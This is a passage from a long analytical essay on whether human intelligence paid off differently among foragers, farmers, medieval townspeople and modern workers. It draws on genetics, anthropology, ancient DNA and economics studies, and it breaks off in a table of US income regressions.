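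Take *U* as 0.03, within Crabtree's range. If each mutation costs foragers 5% of their surviving children, the average person carries 0.6 of them. If settled life halves the cost to 2.5%, *N* rises to 1.2 and then stops. It keeps climbing, by 3.6 over 120 generations, only if the cost falls to zero. Crabtree thinks that nearly everyone would be worse off even if selection had relaxed only slightly, but a fall in *s* from 5% to 4.5% would raise *N* from 0.60 to 0.67. (Mutations with much milder effects would take longer to settle, but those are the ones on which foragers were never under extreme selection.)

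Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, replied in the same journal with *Genetic entropy and the human intellect* (2013). He said in Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?* that Crabtree had ignored selection, which removes serious mutations in every generation. Mitchell also objected to Crabtree's picture of the genes as links in a chain that fails if any one link breaks. Biological systems usually tolerate damage to several parts.

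Kalinka, Kelava and Lewitus (2013), in *Our robust intellect*, disputed the gene count. The X chromosome has an excess of genes highly active in the brain, so scaling up from it probably overestimates the total, which is unknown. They also pointed out that a steady build-up of mutations is a problem for asexual species. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some children inherit fewer harmful mutations than either parent. Many of the genes also have other functions, such as cell division, which selection would protect however people lived.

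In support of his case, Crabtree argues that mobile pieces of DNA can knock out the remaining good copy of a gene in some brain cells, which he thinks makes intelligence less heritable and so harder for selection to maintain. Kalinka and colleagues modelled a single gene and got the opposite result when the harmful version is recessive, meaning that one good copy normally hides its effect. Knocking out the good copy exposes the harmful one to selection.

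The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had a different objection, quoted in Scientific American's *Homo (Sans) Sapiens*. In his view, large brains evolved in primates to handle a complicated social world, and clever weapons and hunting techniques are a by-product. Social life is at least as complicated in a city as in a band, so the pressure never went away. The Week's *Are the comforts of modern life making humans dumber?* includes choosing a mate and rearing children among his examples. Dunbar's objection seems good against the idea that only hunting tested people's wits. But he compares species, and a species can need a large brain without its cleverest members raising many more children than the rest.

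Crabtree's timing is doubtful too. In *The decline in intelligence?*, Collins suspects that a medieval European had little more support than a forager could count on from family. If so, extensive protection from one's own mistakes is too recent to have changed many genes. Crabtree himself writes that peoples who built cities and peoples who kept foraging have about the same intellectual capacity, and uses this as evidence that the capacity is old. A few pages later, he predicts that undisturbed hunter-gatherers should be more capable than city people. Both claims can be true only if the decline is too small for him to have noticed in the first comparison.

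### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

Crabtree pictures a forager working out alone how to throw a spear or build a shelter. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks foragers survived mostly by using solutions learned from earlier generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who died in places where local people had lived for generations.

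In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-stocked ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit lived in the same region by hunting seals, building snow houses and wearing fur clothing. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters there about sixty years later, he learned from the Inuit and fared well.

The Australian explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in 1861. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then gathered and prepared nardoo themselves, ate plenty of it, and grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it removes much of the danger. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

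These cases are strong evidence that inherited know-how matters more than raw intelligence when one group does better than another in a harsh place. Franklin's officers were presumably no less intelligent than the average Inuit. In the equation relating outcomes to ability, know-how raises the level *a*. The cases provide almost no evidence about the slope *b*, because Henrich compares outsiders with locals, rather than more intelligent Netsilik with less intelligent ones.

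His account does suggest some limits on *b*. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about vitamins, and a clever person who dropped an apparently pointless step could have been worse off than a dull one who copied it. Henrich also tells of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s, and with them the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows. They went without for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and showed them how to make them. Nobody reinvented the kayak in that time, despite the need for it, which suggests that one bright person couldn't have done so alone.

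But people have to learn this inherited knowledge, and intelligence may help them learn it and judge whom to copy.

### New tools and new accidents

In "Innovation, Fatal Accidents, and the Evolution of General Intelligence" (2007), Gottfredson argues that using tools invented by others raised the return to intelligence. She suggests that fire, weapons, boats and other inventions, made by a few people but used by everyone, brought dangers for which evolution had not prepared anyone. Foreseeing how a new device might kill you takes the same kind of reasoning as other complex tasks, so less able people would have died more often from other people's inventions.

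She has cited modern evidence from Australian former servicemen. Those with IQs of 80 to 85 died in road accidents at nearly three times the rate of those with IQs of 100 to 115. But cars are an extreme case of a dangerous invention, and drinking and risk-taking may account for part of the gap.

Among foragers the effect would have been smaller, because most of them died of causes other than accidents. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan reviewed causes of death in foraging and small farming societies in 2007, and attributed about 70% of deaths to illness and about 20% to violence and accidents together. If accidents caused one death in ten, and one more standard deviation of ability cut a person's risk of a fatal accident by a fifth, that person's overall risk of death would fall by 2%.

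A difference of that size would be hard to notice within a band, but it is enough for Gottfredson's argument. If children inherit half of the differences in ability, and one standard deviation goes with 1% more surviving children, average ability rises by 0.005 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it would rise by a full standard deviation in 200 generations, or 5,000 to 6,000 years. Selection can therefore change a species greatly even if its cleverer members gain very little. This also weakens Crabtree's case, since he infers from the result of human evolution that the penalty for poor judgement must have been extreme.

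### What living hunters show

Koster, McElreath, Hill and colleagues collected about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 locations for *The life history of human foraging* (2020). On average, hunters were most productive between 30 and 35, and stayed highly skilled for much of adulthood. Men reach full size and strength years earlier, so hunting must take a lot of learning.

The late peak suggests that quick learners may benefit considerably even where methods never change. Slower learners eventually catch up, but if that takes until age 35, the quicker ones have had the advantage for much of their working lives.

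*The life history of human foraging* reports that hunters at the same site differ substantially in skill, but that these differences depend more on how fast skill declines than on how fast it rises. This counts against a large return to quick learning, because decline probably has more to do with eyesight, injuries and health than with learning. The evidence for any one hunter is thin, though, because there are only about 13 records per hunter and luck matters a great deal on a single hunt.

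Gurven, Kaplan and Maguin Gutierrez (2006) found that Tsimane men, who hunt, fish and farm in lowland Bolivia, kept getting better at the hardest parts of hunting for a decade or more after they were fully grown. But Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe (2002) found that Hadza in Tanzania who had spent years at boarding school instead of in the bush did about as well as other Hadza at archery and at digging up tubers. Perhaps these tasks depend more on strength and a little practice than tracking does.

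Good hunters seem to leave more descendants. Eric Alden Smith reviewed five societies in 2004, including the Ache of Paraguay and the !Kung of southern Africa, and found that in all five, better hunters had more children than other men their age. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined studies of 33 nonindustrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status, which included hunting skill, and their reproductive success.

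None of these researchers measured intelligence. If intelligence correlated at 0.3 with status, its correlation with reproductive success through status would be only about 0.06. If the standard deviation of men's surviving children is also 60% of the average, men one standard deviation higher in intelligence would have about 3% more surviving children. The 0.3 and the 60% are guesses, so this only illustrates a plausible return.

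Eduardo Undurraga and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing ability. They followed 1,121 Tsimane adults over 2008 and 2009 and found that those with better arithmetic skills gained more wealth between the two surveys, reported less stress and had healthier children. This is evidence that a mental skill goes with better lives among people who grow and catch most of their own food. But people learn arithmetic at school, and most Tsimane adults have had little schooling. Families that send their children to school may be better off in other ways, and arithmetic is useful for trading with outsiders, which a forager 20,000 years ago couldn't do.

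A study of Yup'ik teenagers in Alaska shows that standard tests can work poorly outside the societies they were designed for. Elena Grigorenko and colleagues (2004) gave about 260 teenagers standard tests of reasoning and vocabulary, and a test of local knowledge about matters such as hunting, fishing and weather. Teenagers from remote villages did worse than those from a larger town on the vocabulary test but better on the local one. The local test was also better at predicting which teenagers adults and peers would rate highly for the skills that Yup'ik people value. Gottfredson (2003) had already criticised the wider research programme on practical intelligence for claiming too much from weak data. A test about hunting should predict hunting skill even if general reasoning helped people acquire the knowledge. Research still lacks a large study that gives foragers a fair reasoning test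 and then tracks their catches and their children.

### Did brains shrink?

In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and argued that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They compared humans with ants and proposed that when groups store knowledge and divide up decisions, individuals can manage with smaller brains, which use less energy. This resembles Crabtree's idea that society makes up for an individual's poor judgement, but DeSilva and colleagues see the smaller brain as an efficient adaptation rather than decay.

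Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the finding in 2022. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years of a record spanning millions of years, so few came from the period when the change supposedly happened. They found in their own analysis that brain size had stayed much the same since our species appeared. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why.

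Even if they are right, the effect on intelligence could be small. People often put the shrinkage since the ice age at around 10%, which is about one standard deviation of brain volume today. In UK Biobank brain scans, volume correlates with *g* at about 0.28. If this relation were entirely causal and held across the centuries, the shrinkage would mean a loss of about 4 IQ points. Bodies may have become smaller too, in which case some of the lost volume probably made no difference to thinking. And we can't tell from a fall in average brain size whether the cleverest members of a band were doing well.

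### Ancient DNA

The most direct evidence on past selection comes from Akbari, Perry and colleagues' *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, April 2026). They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and mixing between populations would explain.

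They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its association with some trait in people alive today. The score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the increase had happened by about 2,000 years ago.

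Migration could produce a trend that looks like selection. An uncorrected analysis of height found an enormous trend over time, which disappeared after the correction. Akbari and colleagues found the schooling result again when they used weights from East Asian data, which share no population history with ancient Europe that could produce a false trend. The result also appeared, more weakly, with weights from studies that compare members of the same family.

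This result undermines Crabtree's assumption about selection. West Eurasians took up farming and built cities during this period, so he would expect the variants that favour intelligence to have become less common. But the result doesn't measure the damage he predicted, because his mechanism involves new and mostly rare mutations, which a score built from common variants would largely miss.

We can also estimate the return that the trend implies. Ten thousand years is about 360 generations, so the test-performance score rose by about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. If the score correlates at 0.3 with ability, and selection acted on ability itself, one standard deviation more ability would go with about 0.7% more surviving children. If the correlation was only 0.1 in ancient people, the figure would be about 2%.

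Selection may have acted on something other than ability. Akbari and colleagues also found a decline in variants associated with smoking today, yet tobacco reached Europe only about five hundred years ago. Those variants must have had some other effect for most of the period, and the same may be true of variants associated with test scores. A variant that helps a child sit still in a classroom would count towards the modern score, whatever effect it had on a herder. The variants that raise the scores for intelligence, schooling and income overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on diet or metabolism could have raised all three scores together. Akbari and colleagues couldn't tell whether selection acted on the cognitive or the noncognitive part of the schooling score, and they found no trend in variants linked to brain volume.

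Akbari and colleagues designed their test to set aside differences between populations and look for a trend beyond them, so it doesn't compare the intelligence of hunter-gatherers and farmers. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on the website Anthropology.net, quotes a writer who made that comparison anyway, taking an early version of the study to mean that hunter-gatherers were much duller than farmers. It would also be wise to wait for other teams to check the method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, used different methods to test 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 strong signals of selection, whereas Akbari and colleagues found 479.

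The study's period also limits what it can show about foragers. Some of the 15,836 people lived as long as 18,000 years ago, but Akbari and colleagues say that more DNA from before 8,000 years ago would do the most to strengthen their results. Farming had already begun in the Near East by 8,000 years ago. A return of 1 or 2% in surviving children, if it existed, would therefore apply mostly to farmers and herders.

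## Farming villages and pre-industrial towns

In online discussions of how intelligence evolved, people sometimes argue that farmers gained so little from it because its benefits were shared. A mutation that made a child cleverer but also hungrier, because a better brain uses more energy, would make the child more likely to die in a famine. There would be a much smaller chance that the child would grow up to invent something that saved the family from the next one. The invention would also save the rest of the village, so the family with the mutation would take all the risk and gain no advantage over its neighbours.

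It isn't clear that a cleverer person's brain needs more food than a duller person's, and the difference may be close to zero. The argument that inventions gave clever farmers little advantage is stronger. Most never invented anything, and neighbours could copy those who did. If a farmer found a way to raise the harvest by 10% and the neighbours took three years to copy it, the lead would be worth about 1% of what the farmer grew over thirty years.

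Farmers need intelligence for ordinary decisions, such as whether the soil is dry enough to plough, how much grain to keep for seed, and when to sell an ox. Neighbours can't copy these decisions as they can copy a better plough, because by the time they see that sowing a week early was right, the week has passed. If intelligence paid on pre-industrial farms, it probably paid mostly through decisions like these. Whether it pays more in modern societies depends heavily on how much such decisions were worth, because for several thousand years most people were farmers.

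### Crops, climate and the first cities

In *How minimal is our intelligence?*, Douglas Reay argues that the timing of the first cities depended mostly on crops and climate, rather than on inventions that everybody copies. A city needs food that lasts through bad years, which in practice means grain. Farmers were digging simple storage pits by about 9500 BC, and by 6000 BC they had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years. The Fertile Crescent had an unusually wide choice of grains, and its short rains and long dry season suited them. The climate became stable enough for cities after the last glacial period ended, about 12,000 years ago.

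Reay then has to explain why nobody built cities in the previous warm period, between 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. He prefers to explain this by diet rather than by lower intelligence. Until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago, he writes, people depended on fish for a fatty acid that the developing brain needs, so they had to stay near the lakes and rivers of central Africa. This is the weakest step in his case, because a change in diet doesn't rule out changes in the mind over the same 100,000 years.

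Storable grain may also have let able people turn good judgement into wealth and pass that wealth to their children. A hunter loses little by sharing surplus meat, because it soon rots, whereas a farmer can store surplus wheat for years and exchange it for a neighbour's field in a famine.

### Schooling and harvests

Most researchers who study farmers in poor countries today have measured schooling, because it is much easier to ask a farmer about school than to give him a reasoning test. Marlaine Lockheed, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Lau wrote the best-known survey of this research, which appears in *Education and Income* (Jamison, Berry and colleagues, 1980), a World Bank volume. It covers 18 studies in 13 countries, with 37 sets of data. A typical study covers several hundred farms and fits an equation such as

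log output = *c* + *d* × log labour + *e* × log land + *f* × years of schooling

The coefficient *f* is roughly the proportion by which output rises with one more year of schooling, among farms with the same labour and land. It was positive in 31 of the 37 data sets. It was negative in the other six, but never by enough to rule out chance.

Jamison and colleagues then sorted the 23 data sets they could classify into traditional areas, where farmers used old methods and rarely heard of new ones, and modernising areas, which had new seeds, fertiliser or machines. Four years of schooling was associated with 1.3% more output in the traditional areas and 9.5% more in the modernising ones.

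Some of that gap could come from differences between the studies, which covered different crops and measured schooling in different ways. In some cases Jamison and colleagues also had to judge how modern an area was, and knowing the results may have influenced their judgment. A study of five farming districts in Brazil avoids much of this problem because Patrick and Kehrberg used the same method in each district. Schooling went with slightly lower output in the traditional districts and higher output in the more modern ones. The effect was clearly different from zero only in Viçosa, where another year of school went with 2.3% more output.

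The estimated gap between traditional and modernising areas shrank as evidence accumulated. Nguyen and Cheng (1997), in *Productivity gains from farmer education in China*, describe a 1994 survey by Phillips that covered 59 data sets, including the original ones. Phillips put the gain from four years of schooling at 3% in traditional areas and 7% in modernising areas, a difference of four percentage points, down from about eight. He also thought the earlier survey's overall average of 7.4% was a mistake, and calculated 5.7% from the same figures. Nevertheless, the claim that four years of school raise farm output has had what *Education, Training and their Enabling Environments* calls an "extraordinarily long life" in development policy.

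Nguyen and Cheng's data show how fragile such results can be. They studied 978 households in five Chinese provinces in 1995 and found that farm income rose steeply with the first three years of the household head's schooling, and hardly at all after that. But the steep rise came largely from two small groups: 48 very poor households whose heads had never been to school, and some fairly prosperous households whose heads had exactly three years of schooling. The 48 households may have been poor for reasons other than lack of schooling, and poverty may have kept their heads out of school.

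These studies probably understate what an able farmer gains, because they compare farms with the same land and labour. They therefore leave out any gain from using good judgement to buy more land. One study in the survey, from the Punjab, found that schooling had more to do with choosing the right mix of inputs than with getting more output from the same inputs.

Tim King, the editor of the World Bank volume, warns in his preface that schooling may be a proxy for ability. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to build schools, but it matters less for the historical claim, which is about ability. If schooled farmers did better because they were cleverer to begin with, the difference between traditional and modernising areas reflects a difference in the return to intelligence. If they did better because of what they had learned at school, it could be very weak evidence about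 intelligence.

### New seeds in India

In the late 1960s, farmers in much of India gained access to high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. The new seeds suited the soil and water of some districts far better than others, so economists could compare how educated farmers fared where methods changed and where they didn't. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, found that the return to primary schooling rose most in the areas that progressed fastest.

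*Microeconomic Approaches to Development* (Rosenzweig, 2010) reports that before the new seeds came, farmers with primary schooling made about 10% more profit than unschooled farmers with the same assets. Eleven years later, the gap had grown to 40% in the states with the most technical change but had stayed the same where the new seeds were of little use. Schooling beyond primary level made no important difference.

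The 10% can be consistent with the 1.3% for traditional areas because the 10% is for profit and the 1.3% is for output, and growing more at the same cost raises profit by a larger percentage than output. If a farm grows crops worth 100 and spends 60 on growing them, 4% more output at the same cost raises profit from 40 to 44, or 10%.

The timing fits the idea that quick learners gain when methods change. In the first season, when nobody had experience with the new seeds, schooled farmers earned no more from them than other farmers. Their advantage appeared after they had used the seeds for a while, then shrank as others gained experience. Since no one had learned about these seeds at school, Rosenzweig infers that schooling made the farmers better at learning.

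Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference in profits between schooled and unschooled farmers. If it did, and schooled farmers were half a standard deviation cleverer, one standard deviation of ability would have nearly doubled profits in the fast-changing states, which is implausibly large. Schooling itself, or the family wealth and connections that went with it, must have accounted for a good part of the difference. Still, the rise from 10% to 40% is the best evidence from farms that some mental advantage became more valuable when technology changed, and it happened in villages, without anyone moving to a city or joining a large organisation.

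The neighbours benefited too, as the argument about shared inventions predicts. Large landowners were likely to try the seeds first, and farmers who lived near them tended to wait. Farmers with educated neighbours also waited longer, but then learned faster. Copying works less well where fields differ. Rosenzweig describes a study by Kaivan Munshi of the same Indian villages, which found that rice growers gave less weight to their neighbours' choices than wheat growers did, because rice is more sensitive to local conditions. A farmer's own judgement should therefore pay more in rice villages than in wheat villages, even where the methods are equally old.

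Farm labourers gained nothing comparable from schooling. Families who farmed their own land sent more of their children to school as the new seeds spread, but landless families didn't respond in the same way. Rosenzweig suggests that labourers don't choose the seeds, so they have no use for skill in choosing them, though landless families may also have been too poor to pay for school.

Schooling doesn't raise profits on every farm that uses modern inputs. In a Kenyan experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave farmers fertiliser in fixed doses, and the more educated farmers made no more profit from it than the others. Rosenzweig's explanation is that the seeds weren't new and the researchers had already made the main decision, how much fertiliser to use. He proposed this after seeing the result, but it is sensible.

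### Test scores on and off the farm

Some researchers have tested farmers' skills instead of counting their years at school because, as Jolliffe (1999) explains in *The Impact of Cognitive Skills on Income from Farming*, workers become more productive through the skills they acquire in school, not through attendance itself. *Skills, Schooling, and Household Income in Ghana* (Jolliffe, 1998) compares households' scores on mathematics and English tests with their income from farming and from other work. Households with higher scores had higher total and off-farm income, but the scores had no statistically significant effect on farm income.

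In a 1999 study of schooling in four districts of rural Pakistan, Marcel Fafchamps and Agnes Quisumbing found that households with better-educated men were no more productive with crops or livestock. These households earned more off the farm, and moved some of their labour out of farming to do so.

Each household in these studies could earn money both on and off the farm, so the two kinds of work can be compared within the same country and period. This comparison is some of the most direct evidence that farming rewards mental skill less than other work does. If a medieval village offered almost no work besides farming, an able villager would have lacked the main opportunity that able Ghanaians and Pakistanis used.

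The Ghana results call for caution because the tests measured school subjects. Off-farm employers may want workers who speak English or have a certificate, but growing maize doesn't require English. The shift of labour also hides some of the benefit of ability in farming. If an able family moves a tenth of its working hours from the fields to a shop, its farm income can stay flat even though it gets more from each hour of farming.

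Farm income also varies enormously for reasons that have nothing to do with the farmer, which makes the effect of ability hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of log farm income is 0.7, and one standard deviation of ability raises income by 5%. With 900 farms, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so a study could easily miss the effect. With 200 farms, the margin is about 10 points. An effect that isn't statistically significant on farms could therefore be as large as some effects that matter elsewhere.

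Poor tests can also hide a return. For *Measuring Skills in Developing Countries*, Rachid Laajaj and Karen Macours gave more than 900 farmers in western Kenya the same tests twice, three weeks apart. They found that the tests of cognitive skill were reliable, but the tests of farming knowledge were very noisy. The questions about noncognitive skills had errors that followed a pattern instead of averaging out, which can happen when some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them.

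Repeating a test only partly corrects for noise in the scores. If 60% of the variation in scores on a test of farming knowledge is chance, a true return of 10% appears as about 6% with one test and about 7.5% with the average of two. Laajaj and Macours got clearer predictions when they combined repeated measures and corrected for systematic errors.

According to a World Bank blog post on the study, the three kinds of skill together explained about 12 to 17% of the variation in yields. That equals a correlation of 0.35 to 0.41 between yields and the best combination of skills, so farmers' knowledge and behavior are clearly related to how much they grow. But this figure includes persistence and farming knowledge as well as reasoning. Since the reasoning tests were the reliable ones, noise seems a better explanation for the failure to find a return to farming knowledge than for the failure to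 find one to intelligence.

Schooling doesn't always raise earnings in off-farm work either. Rosenzweig found no return to schooling outside farming for India's landless households in the early years of the Green Revolution. Education isn't worth much in a poor district until there are shops, offices or workshops that can use educated workers.

### Literacy in medieval towns

A much older case shows the same contrast between farm and town. Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein's *The Chosen Few* (2012) starts from the destruction of the Second Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70, when most Jews were farmers. Over the following centuries, their religious leaders came to require every father to have his sons taught to read the Torah. This was expensive for a farming family, which lost the boy's labour and couldn't use his reading to grow more crops.

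Botticini and Eckstein argue that many Jewish farmers gave up the religious duty to educate their sons by converting to other religions. They estimate that the number of Jews fell from about five million in the first century to little more than one million in the seventh. Wars and epidemics account for much of the fall, and nobody has a reliable count of the converts.

Towns grew quickly in the Muslim empire of the Abbasid caliphs after about 750. Within 150 years or so, most Jews in Mesopotamia and Persia had left farming for crafts, trade, lending and medicine, where people who could read letters and contracts had an advantage. They seem to have left because work in the towns paid better. Jewish specialisation in these occupations is usually attributed to rulers barring Jews from owning land, but Jews in the caliphate could own and farm it.

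Botticini and Eckstein provide good evidence that literacy was worth more in medieval towns than on medieval farms, although they infer this from the jobs people chose and have no wages to compare. Jewish traders also had courts and contacts in distant cities, which would have helped them even if others could read equally well. The evidence about intelligence is much weaker, because Jewish fathers had to educate dull sons as well as bright ones, so teachers hadn't selected the literate for ability.

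Towns could raise the average return to ability only so much, because few people lived in them. In Europe around 1500, perhaps one person in ten did. If an extra standard deviation of ability raised income by 10% in towns and 2% in villages, the average return would have been 2.8%.

### The *Encyclopédie* and French cities

In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer compared French cities before and after industrialisation. They used eighteenth-century lists of subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment with many articles and illustrations on crafts and machines. They took the number of subscribers per inhabitant as a sign of how many highly knowledgeable people a city had.

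Cities with more subscribers grew faster once French industrialisation had begun, but not before. Literacy in the general population was correlated with a city's prosperity at a given date but didn't predict its later growth. In a survey of French firms from the 1840s, Squicciarini and Voigtländer also found that those in places with many subscribers were more productive in industries where technology was changing. As with the Indian seeds, knowledge seems to have become more useful when there were new methods to adopt.

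The lists date from the second half of the eighteenth century, though. A city with many learned people in 1777 may have had few in 1600, so the lack of a link with earlier growth could mean that the lists are too late to measure learning in that period. The set was also expensive, and its buyers included many nobles, clergymen and officials who were rich as well as curious.

Even if we could count clever people perfectly, we still wouldn't know what they earned. A city grows when people move there for work, and a few inventive manufacturers can create jobs for thousands. Much of the benefit that Squicciarini and Voigtländer measured therefore went to people other than the manufacturers. Some of the manufacturers presumably became rich, but we can't tell from a study of cities whether the more able residents out-earned their neighbours by more in 1850 than in 1700.

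### What craftsmen earned

Builders' accounts going back to the thirteenth century show how much masons and carpenters earned compared with the labourers who worked beside them. In England, craftsmen earned about twice as much as labourers around 1300. After the Black Death of 1348–49, they earned about 50% more, and this premium stayed near that level for centuries. Jan Luiten van Zanden, in *The Skill Premium and the "Great Divergence"* (2009), reports a similar fall across western Europe, and higher premiums in parts of Asia such as Indonesia and Korea.

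Between 1400 and 1800, western Europe's cities, markets and trading companies all grew, but craftsmen's wages did not rise relative to labourers' wages. If complexity steadily raised the pay of skilled people, we would expect to see some effect over four centuries in these wages, which are the ones historians know best.

But the skill premium depends on the cost of training as well as on the value of skill. A standard labour economics model, which Rosenzweig discusses for modern schooling, assumes that anyone willing to pay for training can get it. People then enter a trade until its higher wage just makes up for the earnings they lost while training. In this model, the premium depends on what else a family could have done with the money, and ability has no effect on it.

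If a boy spent the first seven of his forty working years as an unpaid apprentice, and money earned 10% a year elsewhere, he would later have to earn 99% more than a labourer for the training to be worth it. At 5%, he would need to earn only 51% more. According to Gregory Clark, the return on land in England fell from about 10% to about 5% between 1300 and 1500, so lower returns on capital could account for almost the whole fall in the premium. The calculation is too simple to justify such a close match, since it leaves out the food and lodging apprentices received and the fee their parents often paid the master. Even so, the fall in the premium needn't mean that employers valued skill less.

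The premium also leaves out the people who might have gained most from intelligence, such as a clever mason who became a master builder and employed twenty others, or a clever merchant, who would never appear in a builder's accounts. Measuring the return to ability within a trade would require comparing able carpenters with other carpenters, but building accounts usually list the same daily rate for everyone in the trade. This uniform rate could mean that the return was low, if employers or guilds fixed pay, or it could hide higher yearly earnings for better carpenters who found work on more days.

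### From today's farms to medieval villages

Even in the most traditional districts in the modern studies, an able farmer has more to decide than a medieval villager did, because he can usually sell crops for money, send a son to the city and hear about new seeds on the radio. In much of medieval Europe, villagers held scattered strips in large open fields and agreed together on what to plant and when to let the animals in. A farmer who thought the village should sow beans instead of barley had to persuade the others. Like the landless labourers in India, he could have had good judgement but few chances to use it. This suggests that ability raised medieval harvests even less than the modern studies of traditional farming imply.

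Medieval farmers had less protection from hunger, however, so a difference that barely affected the harvest might still have affected which children survived. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton examined wills from England around 1600 and found that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. If the richest were a hundred times as wealthy as the poorest, 10% more wealth went with about 1.4% more surviving children. An able farmer who ended up 10% richer would then have had a small reproductive advantage, about the size the ancient DNA suggests. Rich men may also have had more children because they married earlier or chose younger wives, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence.

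A few agrarian societies rewarded mental ability highly. From the Song dynasty onwards, Chinese emperors chose many of their officials through written examinations that tested knowledge of the classics and skill in composition. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), Ping-ti Ho studied men who passed the highest examination in the Ming and Qing dynasties and found that about three in ten came from families with no degree holder in the previous three generations. Such a man could go on to govern a province.

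But the Ming government awarded only about 90 of these degrees a year. If a million young men came of age each year, about 23,000 of them would have been more than two standard deviations above average in intelligence. Even if all the degrees had gone to these men, fewer than one in 200 of them would have received one.

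## Wages and test scores in the twentieth century

English craftsmen's pay relative to labourers' hardly changed between 1400 and 1800, but in the United States, college graduates' pay relative to high-school graduates' fell and rose again within 90 years. Goldin and Katz (2012) estimate in *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure* that college graduates earned nearly 90% more in 1915, less than 40% more in 1950 and about 80% more in 2005.

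Goldin and Katz use supply to explain why educated workers' relative pay fell for so long while American factories, offices and cities were growing. If they are right, the fall isn't evidence against the idea that complexity rewards ability. Employers' demand for educated workers grew for at least a century, but for most of the twentieth century the number of such workers grew even faster. Suppose demand for graduates grows by 3% a year and their number by 4%, both relative to other workers, and each 1% of excess supply lowers their relative pay by 0.6%. After 35 years, their relative pay has fallen by about a fifth, even though demand for them has grown every year.

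Schools can't increase the supply of unusually intelligent people in the same way. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average of their own generation, however many of them go to college. The schooling premium could therefore fall while the return to ability rose. (Schooling might still lower the return to ability, if it taught average people to do what only clever ones could manage before.)

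The schooling premium can also rise when neither schooling nor ability pays any better. Suppose a degree always raises pay by 30%, and each standard deviation of ability raises it by 15%. If graduates average half a standard deviation above other workers in ability, they earn about 39% more. If colleges become more selective and the gap widens to a full standard deviation, graduates earn about 50% more.

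Hendricks and Schoellman (2009), in *Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000*, argue that a widening ability gap explains the entire rise in the college premium since 1950. They had no comparable test scores for the whole period, so they inferred the gap from a model of how people choose their schooling, fitted to data on wages, schooling and ability. "Ability" in their model covers anything that raises a person's wages or gains from school, including noncognitive skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in ability is associated with about 65% higher wages, several times what researchers usually find for test scores, so most of what the model calls ability is probably something other than intelligence.

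Test scores show that a growing share of the most able students went to college in the first half of the century, as Marks reports in *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* (2023). Paul Taubman and Terence Wales found that about 60% of high-school graduates in the top tenth by ability went to college in the 1920s, and over 90% in the 1960s. They pooled results from different tests and samples, so the size of the change is uncertain. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray extended the comparison to the 1980s and found no further change.

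### From a test score to a wage

To estimate the return to ability itself, economists need test scores and later wages for the same people. Much of the American research uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began in 1979 with 12,686 people aged 14 to 22. In 1980, most of them took a battery of ten military tests on subjects ranging from arithmetic word problems to car repair. The Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) score, which the military uses to decide who may enlist, combines verbal and mathematical parts of this battery.

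The simplest regression is the equation for the return to ability, with the wage as the outcome. Its slope *b* includes the benefit of any extra schooling that able people get. A second regression adds schooling:

log wage = *a* + *b*′ × ability + *r* × years of schooling

Here *b*′ is the return to ability among people with the same amount of schooling. If one standard deviation of ability goes with *k* more years of school, then *b* = *b*′ + *rk*. The historical claim is mainly about *b*, because getting into college is one way clever people get ahead in a modern society. Comparing *b* with *b*′ shows how much of the advantage comes through schooling.

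Marks estimated both for two generations of Americans at age 29. The older generation comes from Project Talent, which tested about 440,000 high-school students in 1960 and sent them a follow-up questionnaire in the early 1970s. The younger generation comes from the 1979 Survey, whose members turned 29 between 1986 and 1993. Marks used yearly income and left out people who had none.

| What the regression holds constant | Income gain per standard deviation of ability, Project Talent | Same, 1979 Survey |
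|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 34.1% |
| Family background | 6.2% | 29.6% |
| Family background and schooling | 0.1% | 24.1% |

The average income in Project Talent was 10,357 dollars a year. For someone on that income, a gain of 8.2% is about 850 dollars a year, while a gain of 34% would be about 3,500 dollars. (These percentages are coefficients on log income. That makes little difference for small ones, but the 34% is strictly about 41%.)

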